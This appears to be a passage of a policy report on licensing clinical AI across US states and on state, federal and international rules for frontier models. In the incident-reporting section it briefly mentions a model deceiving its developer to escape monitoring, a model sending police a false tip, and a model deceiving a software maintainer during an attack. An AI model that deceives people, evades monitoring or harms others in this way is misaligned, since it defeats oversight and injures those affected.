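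Any such scheme depends on whether the FDA has authority over the AI, which is unsettled in federal law. States regulate the practice of medicine, and the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that Doctronic's program is a device under FDA guidance. Utah and Doctronic say that prescribing is the practice of medicine. A bill in Congress would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval, which suggests that current law may not. The FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). If it did intervene, it could stop the program in every state that had recognized Utah's trial, regardless of any agreement among those states.

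### Licensing AI like a clinician

Bressman and three co-authors proposed a licensing scheme for clinical AI in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. They argue that the FDA's process suits a program with one narrow task, such as spotting lung lesions, but is a poor fit for a model that can interpret tests, adjust doses and counsel patients. A summary by Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, compares each part of a clinician's license with an equivalent for AI.

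Before being licensed, a system would pass technical tests for each of its intended functions, then complete a supervised period in an accredited hospital or clinic, like a physician's residency. The license would list its functions, the patients it may treat and how independently it may act. The system would take updated tests every year. A board could put a faulty system on probation, require a repair, or suspend or revoke its license, and would publish the disciplinary record. The clinician and the hospital would be liable for harm when a clinician supervises the system, and the developer would be liable when the system works alone on low-risk tasks. This is better than leaving liability to contracts, because it makes the party that controls the decision liable for the harm.

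Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a similar scheme in *JAMA* in April 2026 for systems that plan and carry out care themselves. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gave the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians. The system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialty examination. Clinicians would then review its work with a set number of patients. If it did well, it would receive a license, renewable every year or two, for a defined scope in that setting. That scope might include taking histories and suggesting next steps but not prescribing alone.

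The examination is the weak part. One company reported in January 2026 that its tool had scored 100 percent on questions in the style of the licensing examination, so requiring a median score would screen out very few current systems. Bressman wrote in April that board-style examinations are no longer a meaningful benchmark, because a model can excel at them and still invent facts, flatter the patient or answer unpredictably. Licensing therefore has to rely mainly on the supervised period, but its results are also the least likely to hold in other places. A clinic in rural Tennessee may have older patients, different records and fewer specialists to refer to than the place where the system trained. Bergman insists that hospitals test systems on their own patients, and he cites a widely used program for predicting sepsis that performed worse in practice than its vendor had reported.

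Both groups want a federal body to run the central part of oversight. Bressman and his co-authors would ideally create a federal digital licensing board. The FDA might keep its review before release so that developers need not apply to 50 states, and state medical boards could handle discipline. Bergman's group would have Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, whose certification would bind the states. States would keep control over scope of practice, supervision and enforcement.

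Supporters of federal certification draw their best argument from the history of medical licensing. States have always issued physicians' licenses, but the 1910 Flexner Report exposed wide differences between medical schools, and national bodies then standardized training and examinations. State boards can trust one another's physicians today largely because those physicians met the same requirements. Nothing comparable exists for AI systems, so states that recognized one another's AI licenses now would be attempting what physicians' boards did only after decades of standardization. But a federal certificate that binds every state would turn one assessor's mistake into a national one. Bergman's division of work limits the damage, since a state could still restrict a certified system to tasks that a clinician checks.

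### Whether only people should hold licenses

Some regulators and advocates reject the comparison with clinicians. Washington State's medical commission is drafting a policy that only human beings can hold a license. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and ten other organizations asked the Federation of State Medical Boards to press its members to oppose AI prescription renewals until somebody has examined whether they are legal and safe. "No software application holds a medical license," they wrote in Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*.

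That is right about current law, but legislatures can change licensing laws. The coalition's practical objections are harder to answer. It points out that much of the published support for these systems comes from simulations, company studies and comparisons in settings unlike those where patients now use them. It also expects busy physicians to approve whatever the software recommends, without really supervising it. After an injury, patients may struggle to get the records that would show what happened and who was responsible.

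Public Citizen's remedies would cost companies little and make later recognition by other states easier. Boards would require a record of the information the system used, its recommendation and the clinician's response, including each time a clinician overruled it. A second state could learn more from that record than from an agreement rate. The group also wants a licensed clinician to meaningfully review each patient's circumstances, which would rule out the last phase of all three Utah trials.

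The two sides disagree mainly over whether a physician must review each decision. Bergman argues that software that merely helps clinicians cannot make up a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, because the number of clinicians still limits how many patients they can see. If a physician must consider every renewal, the software saves little more than typing. The case for removing the physician is therefore strongest where patients would otherwise get no care, and weaker for a routine refill in Salt Lake City. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, took a position between the two. In a letter to Utah's board, it voiced concern about the Doctronic trial and asked the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

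### A model law with recognition built in

The Cicero Institute, a think tank that drafts bills for state legislatures, has written the most detailed proposal for moving clinical AI between states. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (version 2.0, August 17, 2026) is a template with blanks for the state's name and the size of the penalties. It creates a new kind of healthcare provider and licenses the company that runs the AI service, not the model.

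A new company normally starts with a provisional license for at least two years. During that time the state can limit it to certain counties, conditions or numbers of patients, and can require physicians to confirm a set number of its decisions. If its results match or beat those of human clinicians, it can receive a full license to practice statewide. The act also has three routes for companies that already have permission elsewhere.

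*Sandbox reciprocity* makes a company in one state's trial program, or sandbox, eligible to enter another state's. The company must submit a complete application and be in good standing, with no active or pending discipline, and the receiving state must have recognized the first state's program as substantially similar to its own.

*Federal reciprocity* covers software that the FDA has cleared for the use named in the license application. The company is automatically eligible for a license, though the state can add reporting, auditing and sandbox conditions where federal law allows. Sherman's example is UpDoc, an AI agent that the FDA cleared in December 2025 to adjust insulin doses within limits set by a clinician. UpDoc could qualify this way for insulin but not for blood pressure drugs. This is close to Bergman's plan for federal minimum standards that states can add to.

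*Licensure by recognition* is the strongest route because the state must grant the license. It applies to a company that holds a current, unrestricted authorization for substantially similar services in another state, and it lets the company skip the two-year provisional period. The state can refuse only if the other state's regulatory framework is materially less protective of patients, the company is not in good standing or faces pending discipline, or the company wants a wider scope or more autonomy than the other state allowed.

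All three exceptions are sensible, but the first compares legal frameworks, and a state can apply a strict law carelessly. The FDA avoided this problem with European drug inspectors by observing each country's authority at work. Under the model act, a regulator who suspected that another state approved everything it reviewed would need written findings and substantial evidence to refuse recognition. Regulators can use the second exception only if they know about pending discipline, and the act doesn't create a shared database where they could check. The act also doesn't make one state's suspension apply in another, so a company that lost its license at home could keep operating in each state that had recognized it until that state acted.

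Tighter rules would be hard to pass. Any general rule that materially restricts these companies needs six votes on a nine-member advisory board. Four members must be licensed health professionals and four may come from fields such as engineering or health technology, so either group could block a rule by voting together. The act also bars other licensing boards, including the medical board, from restricting a licensed AI service. Utah's medical board had only an advisory role, but it could at least complain and get the terms changed.

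The act requires malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, adjusted for the number of patients, for example $1 million per claim and $3 million in total. It also requires a bond of at least $50,000. Adjusting the insurance is essential because one software fault can injure many patients. If a fault caused $500,000 of harm to each of 100 people, their losses would total $50 million, and a $3 million policy would pay each of them $30,000.

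The act also caps damages for pain, suffering and other non-economic harm, at an amount the state fills in, for companies in the sandbox that substantially comply with it. The cap does not apply to gross negligence, reckless disregard or willful misconduct, and it does not limit compensation for medical bills and lost wages. It would most hurt patients with little income to lose, such as retired people and children. A company that entered through licensure by recognition would hold a full license from the start, so it would apparently not get the cap. That is reasonable, since the justification for the cap is that the system is still on trial.

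The record-keeping clause requires a company to keep an unalterable copy of every version of its algorithm, including the weights and instructions, for two years so that investigators can replay what happened to a patient. But the clause does not cover components the company cannot access, such as a general-purpose language model supplied by another firm. In many products, that model would generate the clinical reasoning. If the supplier replaced it, nobody could replay the decision, and a second state could not tell whether the service it had admitted was the one the first state assessed. States adopting the act should at least require companies to record which version of the model produced each response, along with its inputs and outputs, since they can do this without a copy of the model.

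### A license that nobody decided to grant

The model act sets deadlines so that officials cannot block a company by doing nothing, but they cause problems when combined with recognition. Suppose states A and B have both adopted the act, and a company applies to A on March 1, 2027 to run an AI service that treats high blood pressure without supervision.

State A has 30 days to say whether the application is complete. It does not respond, so the act treats the application as complete by March 31. A then has 90 days to decide, but has not done so by the June 29 deadline. If the company's representative swears that the company meets the insurance, bonding, safety, reporting and compliance requirements, it automatically gets a provisional license, even if no official in A has looked at the software. That license lasts 90 days, until September 27, or until A decides.

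On July 1 the company applies to B. B has no duty to grant it a full license, because licensure by recognition requires an unrestricted authorization, and the act defines a provisional license as one that confines the company to the sandbox. The company is eligible for B's sandbox, however. Sandbox reciprocity requires it to be a licensee in good standing in a recognized state, and treats a license that A failed to refuse the same as one that A granted. The company holds a license and has no discipline against it.

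Eligibility does not entitle the company to a license, and B can protect its patients by asking for documents and imposing reasonable conditions. Like any applicant, the company must supply proof of insurance, criminal background checks and the name of a medical director. B can also limit the number of patients and have physicians confirm the first few hundred treatments. Most usefully, it can ask A whether anyone assessed the software, and treat the application as new if nobody did.

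B must do all this by October 29. If it does not, the company can get an automatic provisional license there as well, and two overworked agencies could then have licensed a system that neither had examined. If A's license expired on September 27, B should notice if it had not yet decided. But if B had already granted a license in August, that license would outlast A's, because the act does not tie one to the other.

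States should recognize only written decisions by an official who assessed the system. A license based on another state's decision should end or go back for review when that decision lapses. Deadlines can stay, but the penalty for missing one should fall on the agency rather than on patients. The agency could lose its fee, for example, or have to accept an assessment from an approved outside evaluator.

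### Who would write common standards

States would need shared tests before they could rely on one another's licenses, and the Federation of State Medical Boards is the obvious body to write them. It has 69 member boards, and its services include the national licensing examination and a database on physicians. It has formed a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines for boards, focusing particularly on AI that works with little or no physician supervision. The federation says the group will examine sandboxes, consent, record-keeping and the standard of care. Sherman's timetable included a symposium in the fall of 2026 and a report to the federation's delegates in April 2027.

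The report may come late, because a national coalition is preparing sandbox bills for the 2027 sessions and most legislatures convene in January. Few boards are ready to influence those bills. According to minutes from 63 medical boards, only 24 had put AI on an agenda since 2023, and Sherman thinks most of those are still learning about it.

Sherman's survey of state responses covers bills, sandboxes and possible federal preemption, but no interstate compact for AI. The physician compact could not simply admit software, because its members check medical education and specialty certification. A new compact would also have to accommodate states that disagree about what a license is. If Washington adopts its humans-only policy, it could hardly join a compact that, like the Cicero act, licenses AI companies as providers. Washington could more easily accept Utah's design, in which software does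 much of the work and a licensed physician remains the prescriber, provided physicians still had enough time and information to overrule the software.

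## General-purpose AI models under state, federal and international rules

Many clinical AI products run on a general-purpose model trained by another company. Three US states require the developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but no state decides whether a general-purpose model may go on sale. California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect a year later, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). All three laws let developers meet some of their state duties by complying with a federal standard.

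### What the three state laws require

The laws cover *frontier models*, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later retraining. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York switched from defining a large developer by computing power to using California's revenue test.

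A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides which abilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its models from theft. With each new model, it must summarize its risk assessments and their results. The state can fine a developer for breaking its framework but doesn't approve the framework first. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair defense, but a developer can write a weak framework and still comply by following it.

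New York and Illinois add a requirement closer to a license. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a statement of its names, addresses, owners and contacts and paying a share of the program's costs. The agency has no criteria for judging the statement, so this is registration rather than approval. Illinois can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the minimum revenue at which the rule applies.

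Developers must also report any *critical safety incident*, which the laws define narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, tampering with them or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm also counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

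The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police meets none of these conditions. The Mythos 5 attack on a software project probably doesn't either, since nobody was hurt and the model deceived the project's maintainer, not Anthropic. A shared register built only from the reports these laws require would therefore omit both cases.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
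| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| What a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | Incident reporting, the framework and the audit |
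| How the state designates a standard | May do so by regulation | May do so by regulation | Must do so on the agency's website |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### How a federal standard can replace a state duty

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow to meet the state's incident-reporting rules. The document's reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to the office. California then treats the developer as meeting the state's reporting rules to the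 extent that it meets the federal ones. Breaking the federal standard also breaks California law. The office must revoke the designation if the federal document no longer qualifies.

New York's version, section 1422 of the General Business Law, works the same way, but the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires the developer to send New York a copy of each federal report at the same time.

Suppose a developer learns of an incident on March 1, 2027. Under the ordinary rules, it must report the incident to New York and Illinois by March 4 and to California by March 16. Now suppose all three states have designated a federal rule with a 72-hour deadline, and the developer has chosen to use it everywhere. It files one federal report and sends a copy to New York. The emergency agencies in California and Illinois would learn of the incident only if a federal agency or New York told them, and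 the developer would save only two short filings. California and Illinois should also require a copy, as New York does, because sending one takes almost no effort.

The clauses can also make voluntary federal guidance binding. Once a developer declares that it will use the guidance, the state can penalize it for falling short. This could matter soon because, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), a June 2026 executive order adopted a voluntary standard for frontier AI safety.

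Section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* covers more duties than the other two clauses, because a qualifying federal standard can count toward the whole act, including the framework and the audit. To qualify, the standard must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act and require independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. A voluntary standard would fail the audit condition, so Illinois's clause may be the hardest of the three to use.

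The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, requires a large developer to hire an auditor with relevant expertise each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the rules and describe any material departures from them. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

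The audit under the Illinois act examines the company's conduct, much like the audit behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and doesn't require anyone to test a model. The act entitles Illinois officials to see the report only with the developer's redactions, so another state that relied on the audit could be accepting findings whose details no regulator had read.

### What recognition between states would need

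None of the three clauses mentions another state. New York can accept a federal standard in place of its own, but it cannot accept California's, although the two states' laws define the models and incidents they cover in nearly the same words. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that the states were preparing for future federal rules. If a developer can satisfy a state's law by complying with a federal one, a court has less reason to find that the federal law displaced the state's.

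It would take only a few lines to extend recognition to other states. Another Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, already contains wording that looks beyond the United States. A developer with a substantially similar safety protocol would count as complying with part of the bill if it agreed to be bound by requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice on general-purpose models. A clause for New York could read:

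> A developer that reports an incident under another state's law that the office has designated meets this state's reporting duty if it sends the office the same report at the same time. A developer that fails to comply with the designated law violates this article. The office shall designate a dated version of that law and revoke the designation if the other state weakens the law or stops enforcing it.

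The dated version matters because a legislature that accepted whatever another state might enact later would give away part of its lawmaking power. Colorado's Supreme Court objected to something similar in the insurance case.

States would also need permission to share their files. New York's office may already pass incident reports to "other governmental entities," which probably includes another state's agency. Illinois may send them to its legislature, its governor, the federal government or "appropriate State agencies," which seems to mean Illinois agencies. California's wording is similar.

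Mutual recognition of incident reports would save developers little, because each report needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. Audits cost much more, so recognizing them would save developers far more if other states copied Illinois's audit requirement.

States without such laws already get part of the benefit because, as DLA Piper points out, the disclosures are public and so have effects nationwide. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market and see their laws as a de facto national standard. A regulator in Ohio can read a developer's framework but can't use these laws to punish the developer for ignoring it.

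### Whether Congress will override the states

In November 2025 President Trump demanded a single federal standard for AI, and in December he issued an executive order requiring agencies to act against state AI laws by March 11, 2026. Only the Justice Department met the deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. In January the department set up a task force to sue states whose AI laws, in its view, unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules.

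An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to win in court. Its argument about interstate commerce is difficult because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) considers Illinois's act more burdensome than the administration appears to want, but says it is far from clear that the federal government will challenge it.

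Congress can override state laws directly. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that it would bar state laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development" for three years, so states could not require tests before a model's release but could still regulate how people use AI. The three frontier laws would be at risk, while Utah's rules for therapy chatbots would probably survive. The federal government would adopt much of the states' approach and, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

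The draft would require more audits than the states do. If it took effect in January 2027 and froze Illinois's law until 2030, each company would undergo six federal audits instead of two state ones. The public would benefit from the change only if the federal audits were at least as thorough. Labor unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

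*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators on a Senate draft wanted to override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The power to block a model would be much closer to licensing than anything in the three state laws.

The case for one national rule is stronger for models than for their uses. A developer sells the same model in Ohio and Tennessee, so little about it calls for local judgment. Federal agencies also know more about biological and nuclear weapons than a state emergency office does. Illinois accepts a version of this argument, since its act forbids cities from regulating frontier models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane called a single federal standard the best approach but welcomed New York's decision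 to match California.

The argument against preemption is that a national rule can be weak or late, and states could no longer make up for it. The House draft is modeled on state laws that would not exist if Congress had barred them in 2025. Three years is also a long time to stop states from trying anything new, since developers release several generations of models in that period. Congress could get most of the benefit of uniformity by requiring a common report and audit and letting states enforce those requirements or add duties in areas the federal rule doesn't cover.

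If Congress passes an AI law without saying what happens to state laws, the equivalence clauses will protect those laws only against the claim that they conflict with federal law. A developer that can satisfy the state by following the federal standard faces little conflict. But a court may decide that Congress meant to leave no room for state law. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for breaking federal rules on the registration of foreigners, even though Arizona had only copied the federal duty. The same reasoning could defeat a clause that makes breaking a federal AI standard a violation of state law.

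### Proposals for an interstate AI compact

No proposal for an interstate compact on AI appears to have reached an agreed text or a vote in a legislature. The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "compact" more loosely, calling for strong federal standards that preserve state authority. Congress could write that division of power on its own, and it would not be a contract between states.

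The nearest thing to an AI compact in practice is informal cooperation. Legislators from many states have worked on AI bills together. In an open letter published by IAPP, they said they would share draft model bills and gather comments, but that no member endorses another member's bill. Such cooperation can produce similar laws, and may already have done so, but each legislature can still change its own law the following year.

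California, New York and Illinois would be the natural founders of a compact. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The founders would have to choose between a 15-day and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and one of the emergency agencies or New York's financial regulator would have to cede its role to a joint office. These disputes are small compared with those that nursing boards settled. A first compact could be limited to one incident report sent to every member and one yearly audit, with a joint staff allowed to read the unredacted version.

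Federal preemption is a greater obstacle. A bill that overrode the three frontier laws would also override the compact, unless Congress had consented to the compact. The states' best chance may be to ask for an exception in the bill. Congress has encouraged compacts before, in a 1980 law on disposing of low-level radioactive waste. States formed regional compacts but have opened hardly any new disposal sites, so encouragement from Congress does not ensure that members will carry out a compact's purpose.

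### Certifying jurisdictions instead of companies

Countries have no legislature above them to set a common rule, as Congress can for US states. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes that governments instead create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. The organization would check whether each jurisdiction's laws and enforcement meet the standards, and certify the jurisdiction as a whole. National regulators would continue to supervise their own companies.

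Trade restrictions would enforce certification. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting specialized chips and other inputs to them. Both rules could be conditions of certification, so that a country that traded freely with uncertified jurisdictions could not keep its own certificate.

The design resembles the FDA's recognition of European inspectorates. It would let a small organization avoid handling developers' trade secrets, because the organization would examine regulators rather than models. However, the 737 MAX showed that a respected regulator can approve a dangerous product. Certification is a reason to believe a jurisdiction's assessors are generally competent, but an importing country would still want evidence about a particular model.

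### What aviation, finance and shrimp show

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee air safety, and the FAA separately assesses countries whose airlines want to fly to the United States. When the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but could not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own codes. Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. Thailand, downgraded in 2015, took more than nine years to regain its rating.

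The penalty worked on Mexico because its airlines wanted more American routes and because an airliner cannot arrive unnoticed. A country that downloads an open-weight model, or that has a large home market for its own models, would feel much less pressure.

Finance offers an example of a penalty short of a ban. The Financial Action Task Force, founded by major economies in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and evaluates how countries apply them. It publishes a "gray list" of countries with serious gaps, and banks elsewhere then tend to examine those countries' transactions more closely. In an International Monetary Fund paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Cloud providers, insurers and large customers could similarly penalize a jurisdiction by treating its AI developers as riskier.

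But the task force also found in 2022 that countries had improved their laws much more than their results. Powerful members are also hard to discipline. In 2016 the task force found the United States noncompliant on identifying the real owners of companies, but never put it on the list. This problem would be worst for an AI organization, because the countries with the most dangerous models would be the ones its other members would find hardest to cut off.

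Shrimp fishing offers a closer precedent for import bans. A 1989 US law bars shrimp from countries that the United States has not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled that the United States was applying the law unfairly, because it demanded essentially the same program everywhere and refused shrimp from boats that used turtle-safe nets if their country was not certified. In 2001, after the United States agreed to accept programs of comparable effectiveness, the appeal body upheld the measure.

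An AI ban would therefore have a better chance under trade law if it were based on results and allowed for different methods. It might also need a way to admit careful developers from uncertified countries, which would mean examining some individual companies. Customs officers would find it harder to enforce than a ban on shrimp, because a car designed with the help of a foreign model looks like any other car and has similar paperwork. Controls on chips are more practical because only a few companies make the most advanced ones, though smugglers can still move them through third countries. A ban on a service that runs on a foreign developer's servers falls between the two in difficulty, since a government can at least order local companies not to buy it.

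### Which jurisdictions could qualify now

More recent proposals involve either less or more than certification. In 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, launched a common questionnaire on how AI developers manage risk, based on a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies. It publishes the answers but does not certify the developers. The same year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt work toward superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty that would cap the computing power used in AI training and track chips to enforce the cap. Inspectors can count chips more objectively than they can judge a regulator, but the cap would need the United States and China to agree to restrict their own companies.

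Certification requires national rules similar enough to share one standard, and such rules are beginning to appear. CSIS finds that state and international rules are converging on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation and international meetings have shifted toward investment and adoption. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk, and it requires their developers to test them and report serious incidents. The American states set their threshold ten times higher. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks.

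The EU would probably be the easiest to certify, since one authority enforces its rules for general-purpose models. It could also reuse work it has planned, since Article 39 of the AI Act provides for agreements on foreign assessors. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is a harder case because it has no federal law that an international organization could examine. The best US candidates for a certificate are three states. An AI organization could examine California's emergency office separately, as the FDA did with Europe's national authorities. But California cannot control chip exports or ban imports at the border, so it could not meet the trade conditions that give the certificate its force.
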